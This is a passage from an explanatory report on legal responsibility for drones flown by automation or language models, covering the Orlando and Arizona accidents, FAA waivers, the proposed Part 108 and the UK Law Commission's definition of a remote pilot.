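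The drone reaches the line in 12 seconds. Reacting and halting it with a direct stop command takes about 20 metres, which leaves the contractor eight seconds to notice that the drone has gone past the roof. A contractor who is watching the drone should notice in time, but one who is reading the model's messages might not.

If the drone crosses the line, the model's mistake would matter for some charges and not for others.

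| Possible charge | What the government must show | Would the model's mistake help the contractor? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering restricted airspace (FAA) | The drone was there without permission | Only in arguing for a smaller sanction |
| Lacking the ability to direct the drone, section 107.19(e) (FAA) | The contractor couldn't make the drone comply with the rules | No, it might help to prove the charge |
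| Careless or reckless operation, section 107.23(a) (FAA) | The contractor was at least careless and endangered someone | Yes, if the contractor had taken sensible precautions |
| Violating national defence airspace (criminal) | The contractor did so knowingly or willfully | Yes, unless the contractor saw what was happening and let it continue |
| Interfering with a crewed aircraft (criminal) | The contractor did so knowingly or recklessly and put the people on board in immediate danger | Yes, unless the contractor had ignored an obvious risk |

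The FAA would almost certainly begin with the airspace violation, because it is the easiest to prove and FAA staff must now send such violations to the agency's lawyers. It could add a charge under section 107.49 if the contractor hadn't checked the airspace before takeoff. Under the limit for airmen, the contractor could be fined up to $5,625 for three violations. The firm authorised the flight, so the FAA could also charge it with the airspace violation and, if it had been careless too, with careless operation. The maximum fine for a small business for those two violations is $34,124. If the contractor is a one-person business, the applicable limit is less clear, because the same person is both the airman and the firm.

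Criminal charges are less likely if the contractor asked only for the roof and stopped the drone promptly. The crime of violating national defence airspace applies only where the government has given the restricted area that designation, as it often does for major events. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, but a man who flew a drone over a baseball stadium during the 2025 All-Star game received six months' probation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in Atlanta.

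The case would depend as much on how the contractor used the model as on the model's mistake. In the draft arrangement, the contractor uploaded a route that visibly crossed the line, so the error is theirs. If they approved each command, the log shows when they pressed the button, and the main question is whether the screen showed them where the drone would go. A contractor who was only watching would have to explain the eight seconds. A contractor who was indoors with the client would be in the worst position because, like Akemann, they couldn't see the drone, and they had chosen to give up sight of it before the software made any mistake.

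## Automated fleets: the Orlando drone show and the Amazon crane collision

In two recent US accidents, software flew the drones and the pilot's job was to supervise. At a holiday show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, drones collided in mid-air and one hit a seven-year-old boy. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones struck the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The NTSB mentions no language model in its account of either accident. The drones were flying planned routes, so the accidents show what a supervising pilot can do even when the route is set in advance.

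### Orlando: a show without its final flight paths

In a drone show, every drone flies its own programmed path while the pilot monitors the fleet from a ground station. Sky Elements, a Texas company, planned to fly 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, above Lake Eola. It held an FAA waiver because Part 107 otherwise limits a pilot to one drone at a time.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the preparations, partly from the pilot's account. The crew laid out the drones in a grid on a small peninsula and checked that all the show computers had the same, up-to-date programming. About five drones then did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime. They restarted the whole fleet, removed two drones that still showed a fault, armed the rest and began the countdown.

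But nobody had sent the drones the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. The drones did not rise in even layers as planned. As they moved into position for the first picture, they shifted sideways and up or down, and some collided. Many fell, and one sped towards the audience. The boy was hit in the face and chest and had open-heart surgery the next day, according to his parents in FOX 35 Orlando's *Universal Orlando drones*.

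Two more errors had brought the drones' outer boundary, the hard geofence, closer to the crowd. The whole show was rotated by 7°, which would shift a drone flying 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. Somebody had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. The NTSB reports that these errors together left a smaller safety area than the company's standards required.

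The pilot's equipment gave him little warning. After the restart, every system showed green except on the two drones the crew removed, so a green light evidently didn't mean that a drone had its final flight path. The NTSB doesn't say whether the pilot could have found the missing file on another screen, or whether the software could have refused to launch without it.

After the drones collided, the pilot could have paused the show. He watched the remaining drones and their telemetry and decided that letting them finish was safest for the audience, given the steps needed to pause the show and recover the drones. The NTSB's figures suggest that about 48 drones were lost or damaged, which left about 450 in the air. They finished the show and landed without further incident. That doesn't prove the pilot right, because nobody knows what would have happened if he had paused the show. He thought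 that stopping might itself cause harm, whereas the worry in the UC Irvine tests was that a stop command would arrive too late.

The preliminary report doesn't state a probable cause, the NTSB's formal conclusion about why an accident happened. Its facts suggest that the problem lay mainly in the preparations, which are also the main focus of the remedies Sky Elements proposed to the FAA: more time on site to reduce time pressure, more training for pilots, and a check by an on-call chief pilot or second in command that the crew has completed every step.

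### What happened to the company and the pilot

Within days, the FAA suspended the waiver that let Sky Elements assign many drones to one pilot, pending the NTSB's investigation, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *FAA announces suspension restricting drone company after holiday show mishap*. By early June 2025, less than six months after the accident, the company had a new operational waiver for its shows. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) shows this, because it let Sky Elements combine the new waiver with a separate permission to fly higher at a show in New Mexico. The company later returned to Universal Orlando, and an FAA document for another event (2026) cites an operational waiver that runs until February 2029.

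The FAA also suspended a remote pilot's licence for "multiple safety violations" at the show. It didn't name the pilot, list the violations or say how long the suspension lasted, so it is unclear whether the penalty was for the missing file, the misplaced boundary, the decision to continue or all of these.

The boy's mother sued in August 2025, and her allegations extend well beyond the person at the ground station. The defendants include Sky Elements, two drone manufacturers and a Latvian software firm, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida mom of boy hurt in Lake Eola drone show mishap*. DroneDJ (2025) reports that she also sued the city, alleging that it failed to vet and supervise Sky Elements, and that she accuses the company of having too few backups and relying on a single pilot.

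### Arizona: two drones and one crane

The Amazon drones flew under Part 135, the rules for air carriers, because a Part 107 waiver can't allow a company to deliver other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight. Amazon has held an air carrier certificate since 2020, according to Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) puts the number of certificated drone carriers at seven. Amazon also had an exemption, number 18601E, from rules written for crewed aircraft.

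The times below come from two pages on NTSB Reports, an independent website that reproduces the NTSB's factual accounts: *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and, for the second drone, *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the building site |
| About 6:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstructions |
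| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone leaves Amazon's delivery centre |
| 9:48:08 | It turns east |
| 9:49:03 | Its data end about 150 feet west of the crane |
| About 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Amazon's crews normally scanned for obstacles in the morning and around midday. The crane went up at least half an hour after the morning scan and had been standing for nearly two hours when the first drone reached it. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated the crane's height at 197 feet. The operator thought the drones had hit it at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. The NTSB Reports text doesn't resolve the difference. Nobody was hurt, but one drone's battery caught fire on the ground.

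The NTSB doesn't say what the first drone's sensors detected. The published track shows the drone heading east until its data stopped, with no sign that it tried to avoid the crane. Amazon had a detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors to keep a drone clear of hazards. But in the FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2023), Amazon had asked to use that system on an earlier drone model, in place of human observers, to avoid other aircraft. Permission to use the system for that purpose is weak evidence that it can detect the arm of a crane.

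In its account of the first flight, the NTSB also does not say what the supervising pilot was doing, how many drones that pilot had in the air or whether any alert appeared. After the FAA approved the detect-and-avoid system in 2024, Flying magazine reported that pilots would oversee the aircraft while the system did most of the work. The first drone flew east for 55 seconds before its data ended. If the pilot had neither an alert nor a camera view of the crane, the pilot had no reason to intervene during those 55 seconds.

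The second collision is harder to excuse. The crane operator had stopped work and was assessing the first strike when the second drone arrived. If that drone flew a similar outbound route, it left the delivery centre about seven minutes after the first crash. Even without knowing about the crane, a pilot could have held other flights on that route once the first drone stopped reporting its position. The NTSB doesn't say when the pilot or anyone else at Amazon learned of the loss.

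The FAA and the NTSB opened investigations, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. Amazon paused its flights in the area but planned to resume them two days after the collisions (Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025)). The FAA's summary of its 2025 enforcement doesn't mention Amazon or the crane, but it covers only selected cases, and an investigation can continue past the end of the year. There is no known public penalty against the company or the pilot.

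In November 2026, another Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). The FAA and NTSB are investigating that crash too, while delivery companies expand (Aviation Week, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*). It is too early to say whether the cause was similar.

### How many drones one pilot may supervise

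The FAA has no single limit for companies that hold a waiver. It sets the number case by case, and the numbers differ enormously.

| Company and use | Drones per pilot | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Deus X Defense, flights beyond line of sight | Up to 4 | Waypoint routes inside a geofence; manual flight when necessary |
| Sunflower Labs, security patrols | Up to 6 | Not given in the announcement |
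| Percepto, industrial inspection | The number in its application; up to 30 under an earlier waiver | Preplanned automatic routes inside a geofence, over a site with controlled access |
| Sky Elements, light shows | Up to 18,825 | Simulation beforehand, a second certificated pilot or an approved substitute, observers, fixed rules for stopping |

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Deus X, which runs to January 2030, sets the most specific requirements for the pilot's workstation. Each drone's controller must be clearly marked and within the pilot's reach, and the drones must stay within the 180 degrees in front of the pilot. The ground station must also sound or display an alert if a drone leaves its geofence or loses its link.

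Percepto's current waiver, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), sets the maximum number of drones by reference to the company's application. Percepto announced in 2023 that the FAA had approved up to 30 per pilot, but the current figure may differ. Under the waiver, flights must stop if an outsider enters the operating area or a control link fails. The waiver also repeats the requirement in section 107.19(e) that the pilot be able to direct the drones. The FAA granted Sunflower Labs a waiver for up to six drones per pilot (Design Development Today, *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six*).

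The Sky Elements figure comes from another FAA waiver, *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), which covered one location in Texas for about five weeks in September and October 2026. It required one visual observer for every 500 drones, or 38 for the largest permitted show. A second certificated pilot had to agree to the final show plan and sign the checklist, although for some drones the company could instead use a process it calls the Virtual Co-Pilot. The pilot had to hold the show and land the drones if five behaved abnormally. If three hit the hard geofence, or if two collided and didn't respond as programmed, the pilot had to land the drones immediately.

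Under that last rule, the Orlando pilot would probably have had to land the fleet after the collisions instead of deciding whether to continue. Fixed thresholds save a pilot from making that choice in a few seconds. But an immediate landing isn't safe in every position, so the show's designers have to plan for that before launch.

These ratios don't measure how closely a person can watch each drone. A pilot who checked four drones in turn for five seconds each would leave every drone unwatched for 15 seconds at a time, long enough to travel 75 metres at 5 metres per second. With 30 drones, the gap would be nearly two and a half minutes, or 725 metres. Checking 18,825 drones once would take about 26 hours. A pilot can supervise such a fleet only if software picks out the few drones that need attention and the fleet can be stopped without a separate decision about each one.

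*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) describes a simulation in which 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. Their performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles. Redirecting missiles takes more decisions than watching drones follow fixed routes, so the result doesn't set a limit on how many drones one person can supervise. It does suggest that the amount of replanning matters as well as the number of aircraft.

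### Is the pilot in command only in name?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human can similarly take the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

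The argument fits fleet pilots well. The company chooses the software, the schedule and the number of staff, but section 107.19 makes the pilot directly responsible for the flight. The pilot's duties are so broad that an investigator can nearly always find one the pilot failed to perform. Once the pilot has lost their licence, there is less pressure to ask why the system depended on one person remembering a file.

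The reply is that command has never required hands on the controls. An airline captain answers for the flight while the autopilot is flying, and the FAA accepted automated drone flights in 2016. On this view, a pilot is in command if they have the authority to refuse or end the flight, a real chance to prepare for it and a working means of stopping it. Someone supervising 500 drones can then be in command just as the captain of a ship with a large crew is. The comparison is imperfect, because a ship's officers can notice a mistake and tell the captain, whereas the status display in Orlando stayed green despite a mistake.

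The Orlando accident supports the reply up to launch. The pilot could have delayed the show, and a crew could have found both the missing file and the misaligned centre on the ground. If the FAA suspended the licence for those errors, it punished poor preparation, which was within human control. After launch, the accident fits Elish's argument better. The pilot could see drones falling but did not trust any way of stopping the show to make things safer, so a penalty for letting it continue would be much harder to justify.

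Sky Elements told FOX 35 Orlando that the accident involved "actions outside the scope of our established operating procedures", which places the fault with the people who carried out the procedures. But the company also changed those procedures to allow more time and require two licensed pilots to confirm the preparations independently. The FAA didn't blame the pilot alone either, since it suspended the company's waiver. FAA waivers name a "Responsible Person" at the company who, in addition to the pilot, answers to the agency for safe operations. The company was nevertheless operating again within months of the suspension.

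The Arizona collision supports only half of Elish's argument. On the public facts, the pilot may have had no practical way to save the first drone, because spotting obstacles was the job of crews who had checked before the crane went up. But there is no sign that anyone blamed the pilot. The second drone supports the reply, since holding a flight after losing another aircraft takes authority and a working link, not quick reflexes. If news of the loss reached a manager or a piece of software but not the pilot, the failure was the company's, and the FAA's proposed Part 108 would put more of the responsibility on the company.

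### When a language model replaces the script

A pilot can check a fixed script. Sky Elements had to test its 2026 show in simulation, and any change that could affect the flight required a new checklist. The Deus X and Percepto waivers require routes planned before takeoff. A language model could draft those routes, as in the contractor's draft arrangement. A model that chose the next waypoint in flight wouldn't meet these conditions, and Deus X's permission to fly manually when necessary is hard to read as covering it.

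A script also makes errors easier to recognise. The Orlando drones were supposed to rise in even layers, so uneven layers were an immediate sign of trouble. If a model sends a drone around the far side of the warehouse, the contractor can't tell whether the route gives a better angle or is a mistake. When the pilot's preparation consists only of setting limits, the pilot's claim to be in command depends much more on being able to stop the drones.

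A script isn't always better than a language model. In Arizona, a second drone followed its planned route to a crane that the first had already hit. If a language model had detected the first loss from that drone's data, it might have sent the second by another route. A conventional program could get most of the same benefit by closing a route whenever a drone on it stops sending data.

Suppose the contractor gets a waiver to photograph four roofs with four drones. If the four routes are drafted and checked in advance, the job resembles flights the FAA already permits. If the contractor has to approve every command, 16 photo positions per roof mean at least 64 decisions, spread across four drones in different places. If the contractor only watches, any drone can change course while they are looking at another. That is closer to the Navy task, with its constant replanning, than to watching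 four drones follow preset routes.

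## The FAA's proposed Part 108: responsibility moves from pilot to company

Under Part 107, the pilot of a drone fleet answers for flights that the company's software, schedule and staffing largely determine. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would instead make the company responsible for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, and nobody involved would need a remote pilot certificate.

Part 108 isn't law yet. The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and received more than a million comments (FAA, 2025). The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline for issuing it. The FAA published the proposal almost eleven months late, so it could easily miss this deadline too.

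The final rule may also differ from the draft. The FAA made significant changes to Part 107 and to the Remote ID rule after public comments, according to a guide to the proposal by the news site DroneXL (2025). In January 2026, the agency reopened the comment period, but its notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, concerns only how aircraft make themselves visible electronically and which of them must give way. This is weak evidence that the FAA was more settled on who should be responsible for a flight than on these questions.

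### Permits and certificates

A company would need either a permit or an operating certificate. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means beyond visual line of sight), permits are for lower-risk operations, with limits on fleet size and drone weight. Companies with larger fleets, or with heavier or faster drones, would need a certificate, which would require a more thorough review, a training programme and a safety management system (a documented process for finding and reducing risks).

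The training company Pilot Institute lists eight kinds of permit, each valid for 24 months. The aerial survey permit, which includes photography, would allow up to 25 drones of up to 110 pounds (50 kg) each. It might still not cover the warehouse, because in Pilot Institute's summary a flight within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people requires a certificate, and many industrial estates have that many workers. A one-person firm photographing one roof would then need a safety management system. The FAA would also have to approve the area, and the drone would have to take off from a designated place with controlled access, so the firm couldn't use an open car park.

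The contractor could avoid all this by standing outside and watching the drone, because Part 107 would still govern flights within visual line of sight. A contractor who wanted to work from indoors would have less choice, since the FAA plans to stop issuing Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight. Industry associations complain that the draft gives companies with existing waivers no clear way to move to the new system, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

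For larger companies, a Part 108 permit could be simpler than a Part 107 waiver. DRONELIFE (2025) explains that a waiver for company-wide operations has to be in one person's name, which makes that person responsible for them. A permit would belong to the company itself. DRONELIFE goes too far in putting all the responsibility under Part 107 on the individual, because a firm that authorises a flight also legally operates the drone.

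### The supervisor and the coordinator

Each company would appoint an operations supervisor. In the preamble, which DroneXL quotes, the FAA makes this person "directly responsible for and the final authority" over the safe operation of all the company's drones. Section 107.19 gives the remote pilot in command almost the same role, but only for one flight. The supervisor wouldn't have to fly or watch any of the drones. The FAA wouldn't test or certificate supervisors, and the company would decide whether their training, experience or expertise was good enough.

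A second person, the flight coordinator, would oversee the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. Coordinators would need five hours' experience with the same make and model in the previous 12 months, and a TSA security check that may include fingerprints. They could work no more than 14 hours a day or 50 hours a week. Neither job would require a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's fact sheet.

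The FAA wants what it calls simplified user interaction, in which the drone keeps itself stable and the coordinator uses buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to give simple commands, such as a new speed, altitude or heading. The preamble excludes designs that rely on manual control, including hand controllers with joysticks.

Some flights might not have a coordinator. The fact sheet describes both jobs as required for companies with a certificate, but DroneXL reads the draft rule as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. The fact sheet may just describe the usual case. If DroneXL is right, a manufacturer could sell a drone that no human has to monitor, provided the FAA accepted the design.

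The FAA mainly argues that automation has reduced the pilot's role and will keep reducing it, so a pilot certificate no longer fits the job. It also argues that Part 107 requires a test because it serves many individual flyers who might not know the airspace rules. Under Part 108, the company would have to make sure its staff knew the rules. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a more practical reason. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, he compared the current situation to the "Wild West" and said a common standard that the agency could monitor would be better.

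Automation is a good reason to stop requiring manual flying skill, but a weaker reason to drop the Part 107 test, which has never measured that skill. The test covers regulations and basic aviation knowledge, and a coordinator needs both to decide whether to land a drone. Under the proposal, the FAA would rely on companies to teach this material, which it now tests itself.

### Where each of the pilot's duties would go

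The FAA would divide the remote pilot's work among several people and organisations, and drop some of it. The table draws on the FAA's fact sheet and accounts by DroneXL and Pilot Institute.

| The pilot's duty under Part 107 | Who would have it under Part 108 |
|---|---|
| Answer for the flight and have final authority over it | The supervisor, for all the company's drones |
| Make sure the flight follows the rules | The company and the supervisor |
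| Pass a knowledge test and hold a certificate | Nobody; the company judges whether its staff are qualified |
| Be able to direct the drone | The coordinator, through simple commands; possibly nobody, if the manufacturer doesn't require a coordinator |
| Keep the drone in sight | Nobody |
| Keep clear of other aircraft | Automatic equipment on the drone, with help from a data service; some crewed aircraft would have to give way |
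| Check the airspace and look for hazards before takeoff | The company |
| Check that the drone is safe to fly | The company, through inspection and maintenance; the manufacturer also tests each drone it builds |
| Prepare for a lost link | The company, which must have procedures for it |
| Fly only one drone at a time | The manufacturer sets the number per coordinator, and the FAA reviews proposals to fly several |
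| Report an accident that causes more than $500 of damage | The company |

The manufacturer's role would grow the most. Most drones flown under Part 107 need no FAA certification, but under Part 108 the manufacturer would test its design against industry standards and submit a declaration of compliance for the FAA to accept. It would also publish operating instructions that set the drone's limits, list the required parts and specify how many drones one coordinator may oversee. The supervisor would have to keep every flight within those limits, so the instructions would bind the operator much as a regulation does.

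The company would be the easiest party for the FAA to pursue after a violation. Coordinators would have no certificate to lose, though the FAA could presumably still fine them. Their maximum fine might be higher than a pilot's is now, because it isn't clear that the lower limit for airmen would apply to them. For a company, losing its permit or certificate would presumably be a more serious threat than a fine.

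The supervisor could become the new scapegoat. After a collision like the one in Arizona, the supervisor would be "directly responsible" for a drone they had never seen, one of perhaps a hundred in the air that morning. But the supervisor's job also includes making sure that staff are trained properly and flights follow the rules, so they should have a say in the procedures that a fleet pilot can only follow. Whether it is fair to blame them depends on whether the company lets them ground the fleet when they think something is wrong.

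### Safety objections from pilots of crewed aircraft

Small drones currently have to give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would often have to give way to a Part 108 drone. The exceptions include aircraft using an airport or heliport, in busy controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas. Daleo, a writer for Flying magazine, reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the airline pilots' union ALPA and other groups fear greater risk to crewed aircraft.

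This change would move part of the remote pilot's duty to the pilots of crewed aircraft. The pilot of an old aeroplane with no transmitter would have to avoid a drone that is hard to see and doesn't appear on any cockpit instrument. The business aviation group NBAA (2025) wants all aircraft to be electronically visible, using small portable devices where necessary, and says the draft conflicts with existing rules for crewed flights. The drone company DroneUp also opposes giving drones priority and wants crewed aircraft to carry such devices.

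Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, replies that the FAA has built in strong safety margins and backups, and that the added risk to crewed flights would be about as low as reasonably possible. But according to Ryan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

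### Should a person be able to take over by hand?

Some drone companies also object to losing the pilot. DroneUp argues that "flight coordinator" is an ambiguous title that falls short of the standards for traditional safety jobs, and it wants more demanding training for the role. The objection is more persuasive because DroneUp would presumably save money by hiring coordinators instead of certificated pilots.

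According to DLA Piper, industry groups and many operators warned that the draft effectively rules out traditional manual control. Drone U's *Part 108*, a training company's advice to commenters, accepts company authorisation without new pilot certificates, but recommends that pilots or supervisors keep a manual override for degraded conditions. A later article on DroneXL (2025) proposes keeping most of Part 108 and adding a second regulatory pathway for low-risk flights. A certificated remote pilot would be responsible for those flights and could steer by hand or use a simple preprogrammed route.

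The disagreement is about whether a person with joysticks makes a flight safer. Beyond visual line of sight, that person would steer by delayed video that shows only part of the scene, while the autopilot can hold the drone steady without video. A coordinator who can only order a climb or a turn is also less likely to lose control of the drone than someone steering by hand. But those commands depend on the drone's sensors. If its positioning system fails, a skilled pilot with a camera view might be able to land it when the automation can't.

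The two fleet accidents don't much support the case for joysticks. Nobody could have steered 450 drones by hand over Lake Eola. In Arizona, an order to climb would probably have been enough to avoid the crane if anyone had known it was there.

Manual control matters more on jobs that people and software share. A drone might fly itself across town to the warehouse and photograph the roof, and then the client might ask for a close look at a cracked gutter. Many pilots would fly that part by hand, a metre or two from the wall. The draft rule treats the whole flight as automated, so a pilot who wanted manual control would have to go to the site and fly under Part 107.

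### Could a language model be part of the approved drone?

The FAA's fact sheet doesn't mention language models. A manufacturer could try to include one in the design it declares, but it would first need a standard that the FAA accepts and a way to test software that may respond differently to the same request each time. It would also have to keep records of the drone's exact configuration, so a fixed version of the model would be safer, as with test flights in Europe.

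The planning rules could suit a language model fairly well. Before a flight, the company would share its operational intent, the FAA's term for which blocks of airspace the drone will use and when. A model could choose camera positions inside a block around the warehouse, while conventional software kept the drone from leaving. That would give the model more freedom than the waivers that require a preplanned route. The block would need some room at the edges to allow for the model's delays.

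It is less clear whether the coordinator could type requests to the model. "Climb to 30 metres" is the kind of simple command the FAA has in mind, and a person can't make the drone unstable by typing it, but "Photograph the roof" leaves far more to the software. The preamble lists buttons, knobs and touchscreens, so the manufacturer would have to persuade the FAA that a chat window was also acceptable.

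The ban on joystick flying wouldn't prevent the drone from having a good stop control. A button that bypasses the model and orders the drone to hover or land appears to fit the draft. Lim and colleagues used a stop that returned the drone to manual control, which would be harder to reconcile with the draft.

### Could a model replace the coordinator?

A language model couldn't hold the coordinator's job, because the FAA's requirements, such as a TSA fingerprint check and a limit on weekly working hours, are written for a human being. But a manufacturer might be able to make the job unnecessary. If the FAA accepted a drone whose built-in model monitored the flight, and the operating instructions didn't call for a coordinator, the operating company could apparently fly it with nobody watching, though the supervisor would still be responsible for the flight.

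Part 107 doesn't allow this, even with a waiver. Unlike the FAA, the UK's Law Commission wants to reserve the term "pilot" for a person who can intervene.

A manufacturer would need much better evidence than the few surveys that models supervised in the UC Irvine tests. The FAA, like a European authority, would probably find it easier to accept a design in which a conventional program does the monitoring and the language model only chooses where to take pictures.

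### Connecting someone else's model

Most people who fly drones with language models today connect a general-purpose model to a drone they didn't build. Under Part 108, the contractor's firm would have to ask whether that connection takes the drone outside the manufacturer's instructions. If the model only drafts a route, and the coordinator checks it and loads it in the usual way, the drone hasn't changed. If the model sends live commands through an interface that the manufacturer provides for outside software, the firm would have to follow any limits in the instructions.

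The firm would take a much bigger risk by connecting a language model to the radio link without the manufacturer's approval. The manufacturer would have tested a drone that takes a few simple commands from a trained person, and its declaration wouldn't obviously cover one that takes hundreds of commands from a language model. If the manual doesn't mention outside software, a pilot in the EU's open category is free to use it, but a cautious supervisor under Part 108 would ask the manufacturer first.

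The firm would also have to protect its networks and devices from unauthorised access. Its security policy would have to cover what the model reads as well as who can log in, because outside text can contain instructions.

The FAA would accept designs only from manufacturers in the United States or in countries that have a suitable airworthiness agreement with it. According to Pilot Institute, that would exclude DJI, so a company couldn't use DJI's Copilot to fly DJI drones under Part 108. A flight-test permit would let an accredited institution, such as a university, fly a drone that the FAA hadn't accepted, but only more than a mile from any group of ten or more people. Ramos Silva and Burke could apply for a permit to move their tests out of the cage.

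After an accident, investigators would have better records than they do under Part 107. The company would have to record each drone's flight path and the names of the staff assigned to the flight, and the manufacturer would keep flight data for at least two years. The FAA's list of required records doesn't include prompts or the commands a model sent, so a company that wanted to prove what its model had done would have to save those itself.

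Of the four arrangements, having the model draft the route fits Part 108 most easily, because the coordinator can check the route before takeoff. Having the coordinator approve each command could also work if the manufacturer built the approval button into the drone's controls. A firm that wanted the model to send commands while a coordinator watched would need a manufacturer willing to declare the combination of model and drone safe. To leave the flight unwatched, the firm would also need operating instructions that don't require a coordinator. A contractor who connected a chatbot to an ordinary drone and went indoors to talk to the client would have neither the declaration nor the instructions, and would break both Part 107 and Part 108.

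## The UK Law Commission's 2026 report: whoever can intervene is the pilot

The Law Commission of England and Wales, a public body that recommends changes to the law, published the final report of *Aviation Autonomy* on 20 May 2026. It recommends that a person who oversees an automatic flight and can change its course at any time should still count as the remote pilot, even if they would intervene only in exceptional cases. A flight is autonomous only if there is no such person. By contrast, the FAA's proposed Part 108 would let a company fly drones without any certificated pilot.

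The Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) asked the Commission to find gaps in aviation law and any legal barriers to safe innovation, according to the project page for *Aviation Autonomy*. The review took three years and covered drones, small passenger aircraft that take off vertically, and air traffic management. The final report is 364 pages long, according to New Law Journal's *Law Commission launches recommendations on drones* (2026).

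The Commission started from the EU's definitions, because the UK copied the EU drone regulations into domestic law when it left the EU. Later EU amendments don't change the UK text. The contractor would find the same definitions of "remote pilot" and "autonomous operation" in Britain as in the EU, but the guidance would come from the CAA instead of EASA.

The recommendations aren't law. The government was due to give an interim response within six months, by about 20 November 2026, and a full response within a year. As of 5 December 2026, no interim response is known. Browning (2026), in *Defence takes focus in UK Budget's £400m drone commitment*, reports that the government will set up a drone regulation unit led by the Ministry of Defence. The unit is meant to reduce regulatory barriers and make testing easier, but this doesn't settle who counts as a pilot.

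### How little a pilot has to do

The Commission says the current definitions set a high bar for autonomous flight and a low threshold for remotely piloted flight. In its 2024 *Aviation Autonomy* consultation paper, it found "no suggestion that the monitoring must be continual, or active".

The paper tests this against plans for uncrewed air taxis. Boeing and the aircraft developer Wisk propose "multi-vehicle supervisors", who would each oversee several aircraft and could override any of them. The companies say the supervisors won't function as remote pilots, because software will do the piloting. The FAA imagines a person who monitors passively and relies on automation to tell them when to act. The Commission considers both to be remote pilots because they can override the system.

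The definition requires the pilot to be a human being who is responsible for conducting the flight safely, as well as able to intervene. The warehouse client therefore doesn't become the pilot just by having access to a pause button, and neither does an engineer at the model's provider who could shut down the server.

The Commission's approach also closes a possible gap for language models. The definition of a remote pilot covers a person who flies a drone manually or monitors one that "flies automatically", and UK guidance describes automatic flight as following pre-programmed instructions. On a very literal reading, a contractor who watches a model choose each command is doing neither. The flight would then have no remote pilot, but it wouldn't be autonomous either, because the contractor can stop it. If the ability to override determines who the pilot is, the contractor is the pilot.

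The software may still be unacceptable. According to the consultation paper, the CAA's 2022 drone guidance required all drone systems to be deterministic, meaning that their response to any input must follow from a process designed in advance. A language model that may answer the same request in two ways doesn't obviously meet that requirement. The contractor's firm could argue that the autopilot still responds predictably to each command, whoever or whatever sends it.

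### Why the Commission rejected a "flight supervisor"

Some organisations expect a new job, the flight supervisor, for people who oversee several highly automated aircraft. The Commission decided against making this a separate legal role for now and gave four reasons in *Aviation Autonomy*:

- It would be difficult to distinguish a supervisor from a remote pilot.
- Keeping the term "remote pilot" is consistent with existing drone rules and with the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation.
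- The existing role is sufficient, so a new one isn't necessary.
- Nobody has enough experience of these flights to define a supervisor for every use.

The line between pilot and supervisor is hard to draw, which is a good reason for caution about creating a separate supervisor role. Suppose the contractor approves the model's first ten commands and then lets it send the other six without approval. With a separate role, the contractor's legal position might change partway round the roof. The argument that the existing role is sufficient is less convincing, because it assumes what critics of the definition dispute.

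The Commission acknowledged in 2024 that calling someone a pilot when they aren't constantly at the controls might mislead the public. It thought the advantages outweighed this risk, and most respondents supported keeping the definition for both drones and passenger aircraft. The consultation paper also quotes Mikko Huttunen, who warns in *Air and Space Law* that poor definitions create legal gaps and that too many concepts make the law incoherent.

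In an article on *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), lawyers at Bird & Bird think the pilot matters less than the debate suggests. They argue that the main issue in commercial flying is who the operator is, since a regulator can then deal with failings in the organisation as well as those of individual staff. This is closer to the thinking behind Part 108, although the lawyers still see a role for licensed pilots.

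### One pilot for several drones

UK rules prohibit one person from piloting several drones at once in the open category, but no law specifically addresses the practice in the other categories. The Commission recommends that, if the regulator authorises such flights, the regulations state that one remote pilot can serve several aircraft at once (recommendation 5). It has in mind drones that fly independently of each other, such as four drones surveying four roofs.

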